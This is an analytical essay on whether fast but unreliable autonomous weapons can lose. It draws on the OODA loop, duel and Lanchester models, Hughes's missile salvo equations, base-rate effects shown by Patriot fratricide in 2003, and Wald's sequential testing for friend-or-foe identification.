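# Why fast but unreliable autonomous weapons can lose anyway

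## Why speed is prized in war, and five ways a fast weapon can still lose

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Armed forces have used limited versions for decades, chiefly to defend ships and bases against missiles, and several governments now want to extend autonomy to drones and the software that directs them. Speed is a large part of the reason. A machine can detect, classify and fire at an object sooner than a person can, and many officers and officials believe that the faster side wins. They pay less attention to the risk that a weapon that fires quickly at the wrong things could lose the fight or do its owner more harm than good.

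### The argument from speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described decision-making in combat as a loop of four steps that each side repeats: observe, orient, decide, act. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) use the loop to show where military software fits. Programs that merge sensor data speed up the first two steps, and programs that rank possible courses of action speed up the third.

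Suppose one side gets round the loop in ten seconds and the other in thirty. By the time the slower side acts, its opponent has moved or fired, and the slower side's decision fits a situation that no longer exists. How quickly a force goes from detecting something to acting on it, compared with its opponent, is called tempo. Sensors, computers and missiles have become much faster but human judgment has not, so the person is increasingly the slowest part of the loop. A force that takes the person out gains tempo. Its rival must then do the same or be late every time, even if both would have preferred to keep people in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, US officials have stated that the country may be "compelled" to build fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do, though they have not confirmed any programme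 to develop them.

The argument for speed is strongest in missile defence. An anti-ship missile flying at about the speed of sound covers 20 kilometres in a minute, and a crew that spends that minute deciding whether to fire has no time left to launch an interceptor, the missile meant to destroy it. For this reason, at least 30 countries had deployed defences that can fire under human supervision without approval for each shot by 2015, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One that year. His examples were Aegis, which protects US Navy ships, and Patriot, a ground-based system. Such weapons typically have a semi-automatic mode, in which they fire only when a person approves, and an automatic mode, in which they fire unless a person stops them.

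*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, extends the argument from missile defence to war in general. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They say a strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the decision. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande argue that people cannot handle the data from that many drones or keep up with the pace of decisions, so software will have to. They compare the first country to build such software to the first to build a nuclear weapon, and say its advantage would lie in "speed, scale, and tempo".

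"Speed wins", the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. (The Pentagon has used that name alongside "Department of Defense" since September 2025.) He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The department is also expanding its work on autonomous systems. The group that develops them began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 included roughly $54 billion for it. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target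 date of 1 October 2027, as the journalist Brandi Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

Hegseth's strategy, though, is mostly about a different kind of speed, that of adopting AI. He wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to manage "cycle time and adoption rates". A military can buy and update software very quickly and still set its weapons to wait for a person's approval. The two kinds of speed are connected through testing, which is how a military finds out what its weapons will wrongly shoot at. Hegseth named testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove whatever slows fielding.

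Autonomy has a separate advantage that people often include in the argument for speed. A drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working when jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. This would be an advantage even if the drone were slower than the pilot.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who both teach at the US Military Academy, argue against a ban on autonomous weapons in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They warn that countries that renounce the technology would give up something that could decide a future war in which "speed and accuracy" are critical. The slogans about speed leave out accuracy.

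### When acting first helps

The counterclaim grants nearly all of this. It is that speed helps a force only if the action it speeds up is usually the right one. How often "usually" has to be depends on the stakes, and a little arithmetic makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that an object on the screen really is an enemy. Let *G* be what a force gains by shooting at an enemy instead of holding fire, and *L* what it loses by shooting at something else. Shooting pays on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as

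*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a wrong shot does as much harm as a right one does good, better than even odds are enough to justify firing. If it does nine times as much harm, the force needs to be more than 90% sure. If the object may be a missile about to sink the ship, *G* is enormous and firing can be justified even at a small probability, which is why missile defence is such a strong case for speed. But a faster weapon does not raise *p*, and may lower it if a second radar reading or a radio call would have corrected the first impression in the seconds saved.

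A weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it classifies a friendly, civilian or non-existent object as an enemy. A missed threat is a real enemy that it fails to recognise in time. With a given sensor, designers can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Better information can reduce both. For aircraft, the standard source is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal to the aircraft, whose transponder should reply with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply does not prove that it is an enemy, since the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code.

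The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order to speed up the use of AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. It requires both of any AI that the agencies adopt. Conditions in battle rarely match the given ones, so a useful definition of a weapon's reliability covers both: how consistently it attacks what it should and spares what it should, including in conditions nobody tested it in. The opposite is brittleness, which means working well in expected conditions but failing abruptly in unusual ones.

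*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) is the fullest early statement of the counterclaim, and brittleness is central to it. Scharre assumes that the weapon works under most conditions and allows that it may well do better than a human in normal operation, so he is not arguing that machines err more often than people. He worries about the time between the first wrong shot and the moment when somebody stops the weapon. If a person must approve each attack, that person can stop a fault at the next approval. If the person only supervises, the damage grows while they notice the problem, work out what it is, and act. A weapon that can fire every ten seconds can fire twelve times before a supervisor who needs two minutes intervenes. Doubling its rate of fire would help it outpace an enemy, but would also raise that figure to 24.

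### Five ways to lose

Errors can cost a fast side the contest by at least five routes.

1. The weapon destroys its own side's forces. Human crews commit friendly fire too (military reports also call it fratricide), and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. But copies of one program share its flaws, so Scharre sees a new risk of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons turn on friendly forces at once.

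2. It wastes scarce ammunition. At the extreme, Scharre writes, a faulty weapon could go on attacking the wrong things until its magazine is empty. Price matters well short of that: by the count in CSIS's paper, Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 used about 5,300 cheap Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, and a defender who spends an expensive interceptor on every blip may have none left for the missiles. The approved mission of the new US command includes "winning the cost exchange", as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

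3. Its commanders stop trusting it and switch it off. The Patriot crews of 2003 were close enough to their equipment to disable it and so prevent further accidents, as Scharre pointed out in Defense One. That is a merit in a dangerous weapon, but a battery that is off protects nobody, and whatever tempo it promised is gone.

4. The enemy learns to trigger it. An opponent can probe a program that reacts in the same way every time, and then choose where its shots go. The Pentagon has known this for years: its 2012 directive on autonomy, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it came out, lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real) among the causes of failure.

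5. Wrongful killings bring political and legal costs. Nasu and Korpela, for all their opposition to a ban, note that it is already a war crime to use a weapon knowing that it cannot reliably be directed at military targets. Suppliers may object before anybody has died: Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its products in fully autonomous weapons, a dispute that Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes. And in a tense crisis one mistaken shot may start a fight that neither government wanted.

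People who favour autonomy reasonably reply that machines may make fewer mistakes. Nasu and Korpela expect a weapon with its own cameras, sharing images with others in a swarm, to break off an attack when it detects civilians or finds that the target does not match its information. A 2018 US government paper made the same argument. If they are right, accuracy rises along with speed and much of the counterclaim fails, though not all of it. Scharre is concerned about rare mistakes that come in bunches or that an enemy has arranged, and an average error rate counts these the same as any others. He imagined a weapon that performs perfectly 99.99% of the time and fails very badly in the remainder. Whether those failures matter more than the seconds gained is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town.

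### Why the record of older weapons bears on AI

Public evidence on AI-controlled weapons in combat is limited. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded a drone with true autonomy from end to end, though Russia's V2U has come closest. This is hard to reconcile with their later statement that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Transformer's 2026 explainer, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, supports the more cautious statement. It says people still take part at some point, as with the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that can complete an attack once a human has selected the target. So most of the historical record concerns automated systems that followed fixed rules, or weapons that people fired themselves.

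That record is still relevant, for two reasons. First, US policy defines an autonomous weapon by what the human operator does, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that the machine's technical sophistication is not the test. A decades-old missile battery in automatic mode is therefore a supervised autonomous weapon, with or without AI. Nor does US policy reserve the decision to fire for people in future. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the "human in the loop" requirement officials like to cite does not exist; the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Second, a crew, a rule-based computer and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) all face the same problem. Each must decide from imperfect signals, in limited time, whether to fire, and each can err through false alarms or missed threats.

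The inference has limits. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always transfer to another, and this is even more of a concern when comparing systems half a century apart. An accident in which a tired crew misread a display is weak evidence about image-recognition software, but one in which a computer classified a friend as an enemy because its rules did not cover the case is much better evidence, since learned rules can have gaps too. The setting has also changed, probably for the worse. Autonomous targeting was once largely confined to places with few civilians, but Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread it to more kinds of target and environment, where there will be more things that a weapon should not hit.

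Evidence on whether accuracy or speed decides the outcome comes from mathematical models, combat records, field reports of deception, controlled experiments on AI, and accident inquiries, including some into ships and bases that held their fire too long.

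## Mathematical models of shooting first and hitting

Most of the standard mathematical models of combat include both speed and accuracy, so they can show how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Four are simple enough to solve by hand: two gunmen taking turns, two duellists choosing their moment, two armies firing continuously, and two fleets exchanging missiles. In all four, accuracy means the chance that a shot aimed at a real enemy hits.

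### Taking turns

Two sides shoot alternately until one scores a hit. The side that shoots first hits with probability *a* each time, and its opponent with probability *b*. The first shooter may win at once, which has probability *a*. Otherwise the fight goes on only if both miss, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and then they are back where they started. So the first shooter's chance of winning, *W*, satisfies *W* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*W*, which gives

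*W* = *a* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*).

If two sides take turns shooting until one is hit, the side that shoots first has a better than even chance of winning only if *a* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*), where *a* is its chance of hitting with each shot and *b* is its opponent's. Against an opponent who hits 60% of the time, the first shooter needs to hit more than 37.5% of the time. If it hits only 30% of the time, it wins about 42% of fights.

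Shooting first helps a side more when its shots are likely to hit. When the two sides are equally accurate, the formula simplifies to 1/(2 − *a*). The side that shoots first then has a 53% chance of winning if both hit with 10% of their shots, and a 91% chance if both hit with 90%.

Whether a side should wait to improve its aim depends heavily on how likely the opponent's next shot is to hit. The 30% shooter would not necessarily have done better by holding its fire. Even if letting its opponent shoot first gave it time to improve its aim so much that it never missed for the rest of the fight, it would win only 40% of the time, because the opponent's opening shot would kill it in the other 60%. Waiting can be better against an opponent that hits only 20% of the time. A side that shoots first at 10% accuracy then wins 36% of the time, while one that waits, shoots second and hits half the time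 wins 67%.

Real weapons do not take turns. In *stochastic duels*, a family of models that Clinton Ancker and a colleague began developing in the 1950s, each side fires at its own pace. *The Status of Developments in the Theory of Stochastic Duels* (Ancker, 1966) explains that these models can be solved because the duel is equivalent to a race in which each side fires at its own passive target and whoever hits first wins. Suppose shots come at random intervals, averaging *r* a minute for the first side and *s* a minute for the second, and each shot hits with probability *a* for the first side and *b* for the second. The first side then wins with probability *ar*/(*ar* + *bs*).

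In this model, only the product of firing rate and accuracy matters, so a weapon that fires twice as fast and hits half as often is equally good if ammunition is unlimited. Ancker found that a limit on ammunition can change the odds a great deal, and it hurts the inaccurate side more. For example, if a fast side fires two shots a minute and hits with 30% of them, and an accurate side fires one a minute and hits with 60%, each wins half the time with unlimited ammunition. Limiting only the fast side to two rounds cuts its chance of winning to 36%, while limiting only the accurate side to two rounds cuts its chance to 47%. Limited ammunition therefore matters a lot for a battery with a handful of interceptors, but hardly at all for a drone with a belt of cheap bullets.

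### Choosing the moment

Ancker's duels begin when the shooting starts. In the late 1940s, mathematicians at RAND, an American think tank, used game theory to study when a duelist should start shooting. AYE Conference's *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels* includes one of those mathematicians' recollections of how they took up the problem. In the duel Blackwell described, two people with one bullet each walk toward each other, and anyone who misses has to keep walking. He and his colleagues worked out the theory of when to fire in about a day.

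Each duellist's chance of a hit rises from zero at long distance to certainty at point-blank range. In the *noisy duel*, each can hear the other's shot. Suppose that at their current distance one duellist would hit with probability *a* and his opponent with probability *b*. If he fires now, he wins with probability *a*. If he waits and his opponent fires now, he survives with probability 1 − *b* and can then walk up and take a shot that cannot miss. So he should fire once *a* is greater than 1 − *b*, that is, once the two hit chances add up to more than 1. The same reasoning gives his opponent the same distance, so both should fire when they reach it. If they are equally good shots, this is the distance at which each has a 50% chance of hitting.

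Firing before then lowers a duellist's expected payoff. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the payoffs, counting a win as +1 and a death as −1. A duellist who fires early at accuracy *a* wins with probability *a* and otherwise faces a shot that is certain to hit, so his expected payoff is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1. At 30% accuracy this is −0.4, because he wins 30% of the time and dies the other 70%.

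Duellists should fire before they are sure of hitting. If one hits 70% of the time at a distance where the other hits 30%, both should fire at that distance. The poorer shot gains nothing by waiting, because the better shot is about to fire at him. Better sights for either side move this point farther out, so accuracy lets a side shoot sooner without regretting it.

Blackwell then thought of the *silent duel*, in which neither duellist can hear the other fire. A duellist cannot tell whether his opponent has already fired and missed, so he cannot safely wait until point-blank range. He also has to randomise the distance at which he fires, because an opponent who knew it would fire just before. Kun (2018), in *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo*, traces the general solution, with several bullets a side, to a 1957 paper by Rodrigo Restrepo.

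In the simplest case, each duellist has one bullet and a hit chance that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The best strategy is to hold fire until the hit chance, *x*, reaches one third, then choose the moment at random with probability density 1/(4*x*³). Someone following it fires before reaching 45% accuracy about half the time. Against such an opponent, a duellist who fires at 30% accuracy wins 30% of the time and dies 35% of the time, and both survive the other 35%. Firing that early is a slight disadvantage here, but a much larger one in the noisy duel.

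So most of the penalty for a premature shot comes from the opponent knowing about it. A missile launch that shows up on radar is closer to the noisy duel, and a covert attack whose failure nobody notices is closer to the silent one. The 70% figure also depends on each side having a single bullet. A launcher with 20 missiles left can fire again after a miss, so the argument for waiting is weaker.

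It is weaker still if the sides may fail to see each other. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* treats the case in which Red can see Blue from the start, but Blue detects Red at some random distance and Red does not know when. *Games of Timing with Detection Uncertainty and Numerical Estimates* (Bednarz, Muench and colleagues, 2019) covers a game in which both sides are uncertain. The game has the form of a silent duel between a vehicle that has one chance to refuel on its way across country and an opponent who can put one obstacle in its path. In the main example, each side does best to act as soon as it detects the other.

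Changing one payoff parameter from −0.0736 to −0.17 reversed the advice. Neither side should then act in the first 56% of the interval, and the opponent with the obstacle should hold it until the very end 84% of the time. Acting on first sight and waiting can each be right in the same game, depending on how the payoffs change with time, which a commander will rarely know precisely.

### Lanchester's square law

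Duels have one shooter on each side. The best-known equations for battles between whole armies are named after Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them in 1916. An American naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, had derived a version for warships in 1902, but the Navy kept his paper classified until 1972, according to *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992).

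Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) explains the square law by comparing swords with rifles. Swordsmen can fight only when they are next to an enemy, so the rest of a large army waits, and its strength grows in proportion to its numbers. Riflemen can all fire at once, so a larger force both inflicts casualties faster and spreads the enemy's fire over more people. Its strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers.

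In symbols, let one side have *A* units, each firing *r* shots a minute with accuracy *a*, and let the other have *B* units firing *s* shots a minute with accuracy *b*. Each side loses units at a rate set by the other's fire:

d*B*/d*t* = −*raA*  and  d*A*/d*t* = −*sbB*.

*raA*² − *sbB*² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with *A* units wins if *raA*² is greater than *sbB*². In Airminded's example, an army of 500 is evenly matched against another army of 500 but beats two armies of 250 if it fights them one after the other. According to the equations, it has about 354 survivors after both battles if all the soldiers are equally good.

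As in the random duel, killing power is rate of fire times accuracy, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. The number of units matters more than either, because a side with half as many units needs four times the killing power per unit to break even. Ancker reports that many small random duels add up to the square law when everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. When only one pair fights at a time, they add up to Lanchester's *linear law*, under which a side with half as many units needs only twice the killing power per unit.

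The assumptions are strict. Every unit is in range of every enemy, accuracy never changes, and no unit fires on its own side. As soon as a target is out of action, everyone knows it and shifts fire to another.

The last assumption is easy to relax, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two forces start with equal numbers and equal killing power, and then one doubles its rate of fire without becoming less accurate. By the square law, it now wins with 71% of its force intact. But suppose its faster fire also kills one friend for every two enemies. It still loses units to the enemy at the old rate, and it loses just as many to its own fire, because half of its doubled kill rate equals the old rate. Both sides' losses have therefore doubled. Neither side wins, as before the upgrade, but both forces shrink twice as fast.

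A force that multiplies its kill rate by *m* gains nothing if it kills 1 − 1/*m* friends for every enemy. If automation doubles the kill rate, the force can inflict a good deal of friendly fire and still win the battle, because the gain is cancelled only when it kills one friend for every two enemies. If automation raises the kill rate by only 25%, one friend for every five enemies cancels the gain.

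The square law describes real land battles poorly. Hughes reports that analysts broadly agree on this, and explains it partly by terrain, which favours the defender. Another reason is that fire on land can achieve a lot without killing anyone, by forcing the enemy to take cover. The equations leave out this effect, which favours fast, inaccurate fire. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law against air combat data from several campaigns and found that it did not hold there either. The law treats the two sides alike, but attackers and defenders followed different patterns.

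The assumptions hold better at sea, where there are no hills to hide behind. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall that tested two simple equations, one for continuous fire and one for salvoes, on historical naval battles. The equations reproduced the results only when Beall entered which ships had actually fired, when, at whom, and how often they hit. Hit rates were often unexpectedly low. Hughes concluded that without these inputs, no model, however complex, can predict a battle. The equations are useful for studying how speed, accuracy and numbers trade off, but planners are liable to overestimate accuracy.

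### Missile salvoes

Gunfire wears a fleet down gradually, whereas missiles arrive together. The defenders shoot down as many as they can, and the battle may be over a minute later. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the *salvo equations* for this kind of fighting, and Wills (2022) says they have become "a standard method" of understanding it.

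Suppose *A* ships each fire *n* missiles with accuracy *a* at *B* ships. Each defending ship can stop *d* accurate missiles, and it takes *h* hits to put a ship out of action. Then

defenders lost = (*naA* − *dB*) / *h*,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of *B*. Hughes counts a ship as lost when it can no longer fight, whether or not it sinks; sinking it takes about two to four times as much ordnance. His student Jeffrey Cares put the equation into words, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) records: effective power is the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions, and the damage depends on how it compares with the target's *staying power*, the number of hits it can absorb.

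The subtraction makes this model different from the others. Suppose three ships attack three others. Each ship can stop three missiles, and one hit puts it out of action. The attackers fire first, launching six missiles each, 18 in all, and any defenders still in action reply with four accurate missiles each.

| Accuracy of the first salvo | Accurate missiles | Defenders lost | Accurate missiles in reply | Attackers lost |
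|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 56% | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 61% | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 67% | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At 50% accuracy, the defenders stop all nine good missiles, and their reply of 12 overwhelms the attackers' defences and puts all three ships out of action. At 67%, the first salvo wins outright. The top two rows make the most instructive comparison, because a single extra accurate missile removes one defender. The remaining two cannot get anything past the attackers' defences, so the attackers lose no ships instead of all three. Hughes calls this situation unstable and warns that the risk of it grows as fleets' striking power increases faster than their ability to survive hits.

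In this model, halving a force's accuracy can reduce the effect of its fire to nothing, whereas in the earlier models it only halved the effect. This is why Hughes separates *firepower*, the number of shots a force fires, from *striking power*, the number of accurate shots, and complains that people "frequently but unwisely" compare ships by firepower.

The model still favours the fast side in two ways. First, the attackers could have made up for poor accuracy by firing more missiles. With eight missiles a ship, they would have won outright at 50% accuracy, just as they did with six at 67%. Second, firing first can save the attackers' fleet if the salvo is good enough. If both sides had fired at the same moment, with the attackers at 67%, each would have lost all three ships. By firing first, the attackers won without losing any. Naval writers who use the equations speak of "firing effectively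 first", a phrase that CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations* examines. The top and bottom rows of the table differ in how effective the first salvo is.

Hughes concluded from his equations that having more ships helps more consistently than any other advantage. To match an enemy with twice as many ships, a fleet needs ships that are each twice as good at striking, at shooting down missiles and at absorbing hits. This result can support the case for many cheap drones over a few excellent ones, as long as the calculation includes the drones' accuracy.

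The sharp jumps in the table are partly an artefact of treating averages as certainties. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) replaces the fixed numbers with random ones. As a rough version of this, suppose each of the 18 missiles independently has a 50% chance of being accurate, and the defenders still stop nine. At least one missile then gets through 41% of the time, and the first salvo wins outright 12% of the time. At 67% accuracy, these figures rise to 89% and 61%. The results now change smoothly with accuracy, but still steeply, since raising it from 50% to 67% makes an outright win about five times as likely.

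The assumption that missiles hit or miss independently is doubtful when they all run the same program. In the extreme case, all 18 hit or miss together, so the chance of an outright win equals the accuracy of a single missile. That raises the chance from 12% to 50% for missiles that are 50% accurate, but lowers it from more than 99% to 90% for missiles that are 90% accurate. Shared flaws therefore help a weak salvo, which needs luck to win anyway, and hurt a strong one. Scharre's worry about identical machines failing together applies most to forces that expect to win.

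When Hughes wrote in 1992, no fleet had fought the kind of missile battle that the equations describe. He preferred the term "corroboration" to "validation" because no amount of testing settles whether a combat model is right. The basic version also leaves out weapon range and scouting quality. A fleet that can find its enemy and strike from beyond the enemy's reach can fire badly several times without being hit in return.

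### What the models leave out

None of the four models includes political consequences. The fight ends when one side is gone, and the result is the same even if an airliner was passing overhead or an ally withdrew its support the next morning. All four also assume that accuracy depends on skill and equipment, and that the opponent cannot learn to reduce it. Ancker lists variants in which accuracy improves from round to round as gunners find the range. An enemy who has studied how a weapon picks its targets would instead make its accuracy fall, possibly between battles, a change that a model of a single battle cannot represent.

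The largest omission in these models is identification. Every target is an enemy, so a bad shot can only miss. In the rule for firing given earlier, *L* is the harm done by shooting at something other than an enemy. The models in effect set *L* to zero, apart from the wasted round and the lost time. They leave out false alarms and the share of objects in view that are friendly or civilian. This omission makes the fast side look better than it should, but that side can still lose in all four models.

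RAND's mathematicians studied the problem of telling friend from foe separately from their work on duels. *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe* (Bellman, Blackwell and Lasalle, 1949), written in the same years as the work on duels, analyzes a player who must choose between two courses of action.

*A Duel Involving False Targets*, published in *Operations Research*, combines the two problems. A defender has a limited number of weapons and a sensor that sometimes classifies false targets as real. The attacker chooses when to attack, knows how many weapons the defender has left, and can change the plan as that number falls. A defender who fires at every contact therefore wastes ammunition and lets the attacker wait until the stock is low. The defender's best policy depends on the time remaining, the number of weapons left and the rate at which false targets appear,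 and it may sometimes require holding fire on a contact that looks real.

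## How the share of friendly traffic sets the value of waiting

How often a hostile-looking contact really is hostile depends partly on the sensor and partly on the *base rate*, the share of enemies among all the objects the system sees. When the base rate is very low, a classifier that is almost always right can still be wrong about a large fraction of the objects it labels as enemies, which are the ones somebody fires on.

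### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which independently advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed how Patriot batteries performed in the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while the US-led coalition's aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The board rounded this to 4,000 friends for every enemy.

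Suppose a classifier recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for an enemy. Over the month it would produce nine correct "hostile" calls and about four false alarms, so about a third of its hostile calls would be wrong. If it mistook one sortie in 1,000, which is still 99.9% accuracy on friendly aircraft, it would produce 41 false alarms, and about four fifths of its hostile calls would be wrong. In general, with *F* friends, *E* enemies, a false-alarm rate *f* and a detection rate *h*, the share of hostile calls that are wrong is

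*fF* / (*fF* + *hE*).

The real Patriot batteries did better than either example. They shot down two friendly aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie. But the crews engaged only 11 objects, so 18% of their targets were friendly.

Neither percentage is very reliable. Eleven engagements are so few that they are statistically compatible with a long-run share anywhere from about 2% to about 50%. The rate per sortie depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, because several of the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot fire units could observe the same aircraft. The board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation would be roughly one in a million. The share of engagements, 2 in 11, does not depend on this choice.

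### The firing threshold

In terms of odds, the firing rule given earlier is to shoot when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*G*. Here *L* is the loss from a wrong shot, and *G* is both the gain from a right shot and the loss from missing a threat.

Before anyone looks at the sensor, the odds are simply the number of enemies per friend. A reading then multiplies them by the *evidence ratio*, which is how many times likelier that reading would be if the object were an enemy than if it were a friend. So the force should fire when

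evidence ratio > (friends per enemy) × (*L* / *G*).

This is a standard result of signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) explains it for people classifying what they see on a screen, and one of its examples can be adapted to weapons. If enemies are twice as common as friends but a wrong shot is three times as bad as a missed threat, the evidence has to favour "enemy" by 1.5 to 1 to justify firing.

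When there are 4,000 friends per enemy and a missed threat is 100 times as bad as a wrong shot, the battery should fire only if the evidence favours "enemy" by at least 40 to 1. In a mass raid with ten enemies per friend and the same weighting of errors, it should fire unless the evidence favours "friend" by more than 1,000 to 1.

A hypothetical sensor shows how badly a setting chosen for one situation can perform in the other. The sensor takes one reading of each object. Readings for friends and enemies follow bell curves of equal width with centres six standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify about one object in 740. The table gives the expected number of errors.

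| Threshold for firing | Iraqi sky: 41,000 friends, 9 missiles | Mass raid: 10 friends, 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 in favour of "enemy" | 6 friends shot, 0.08 missiles missed | 0.002 friends shot, 0.9 missiles missed |
| Anything short of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "friend" | 1,300 friends shot, 0.0002 missiles missed | 0.3 friends shot, 0.002 missiles missed |

In Iraq, the raid setting would have led to an air force's worth of friendly aircraft being shot down. The Iraqi setting would let about one missile through in the raid, which is far worse than losing the raid setting's average of 0.3 friendly aircraft, given how the two errors are weighted here. The real Patriot had a milder version of the first problem. The Defense Science Board found that its largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a sky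 full of friendly aircraft.

The Army later changed the settings by type of target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, in automatic mode. This fits the rule, since few friendly objects fly like a ballistic missile. But it works only if the system classifies the object correctly. In 2003 it classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, and crews may still engage both categories automatically.

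The formula also depends on how bad it is to miss a missile compared with shooting down a friendly aircraft, which is much harder to estimate than the traffic. With a threshold of 40 to 1, an object that only just reaches it has a 1% chance of being an enemy. This threshold is based on the assumption that stopping one missile is worth shooting down 100 friendly aircraft, which few air forces would accept. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 4,000 to 1. But the coalition feared that Iraqi missiles carried chemical warheads, and a commander who expected one to land on a crowded base could have defended a very high *G*. Maniscalco and colleagues insist that a threshold is optimal only for a stated weighting of the errors, so two officers who agree on everything the radar shows can still disagree about whether to fire.

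### What another look buys

So far the choice has been between firing and holding fire, but a crew can often look again first. The theory of when to do so came out of anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a firing trial early once the result was clear. The question reached the statistician Abraham Wald, who devised the *sequential probability ratio test* in 1943 (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020, *A Review of Sequential Analysis*). Officials kept the test secret for a time because they thought it useful, and Wald published it in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

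The test multiplies together the evidence ratios from successive looks. The observer decides "enemy" if the product rises above an upper limit, decides "friend" if it drops below a lower limit, and otherwise looks again. To keep the false-alarm rate near *f* and the rate of missed threats near *m*, the upper limit should be about (1 − *m*)/*f* and the lower one about *m*/(1 − *f*).

Take a sensor that is right 90% of the time at each look. A reading of "enemy" multiplies the evidence ratio by nine, and a reading of "friend" divides it by nine. Starting from 4,000 friends per enemy, the chance that the object is an enemy rises as follows if every look reads "enemy":

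| Looks reading "enemy" | Evidence ratio | Chance of an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 81 | 2% |
| 3 | 729 | 15% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 62% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 94% |

An observer who stops as soon as one kind of reading leads the other by four takes five looks on average and is wrong about one object in 6,600. An observer who took a fixed number of looks and went with the majority would need 13 to be as accurate. The first rule, Wald's test, saves time because the observer takes few looks in clear cases and many in doubtful ones. If the looks are independent, no other test with the same error rates requires fewer on average.

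Some objects take much longer than average to identify, though, and an incoming missile limits how long a battery crew can wait. Wojton and colleagues quote a military handbook on reliability testing that advises planners to allow time for the longest test they can permit, not the expected one. The crew has to do the same, and when time runs out it must go back to the simple firing threshold with whatever evidence it has.

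How long to keep looking depends on how much harm delay does. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, a lecture on the Navy captain's problem, assigns a loss to each of the two kinds of error and to every further look. Another look is worth taking only if it might change the decision and the errors it would prevent would do more harm than the delay.

Suppose the 90% sensor has read "enemy" twice in the Iraqi sky, and a missed threat is again 100 times as bad as a wrong shot. The evidence ratio of 81 is above the threshold of 40, so firing is better than letting the object go. But the object is still 98% likely to be a friend, and a third look would spare nine friends out of ten. It would also let some missiles through by wrongly reading "friend". Even so, the third look is worth taking unless the delay would cause more than about 38% of the interceptions that follow it to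 fail.

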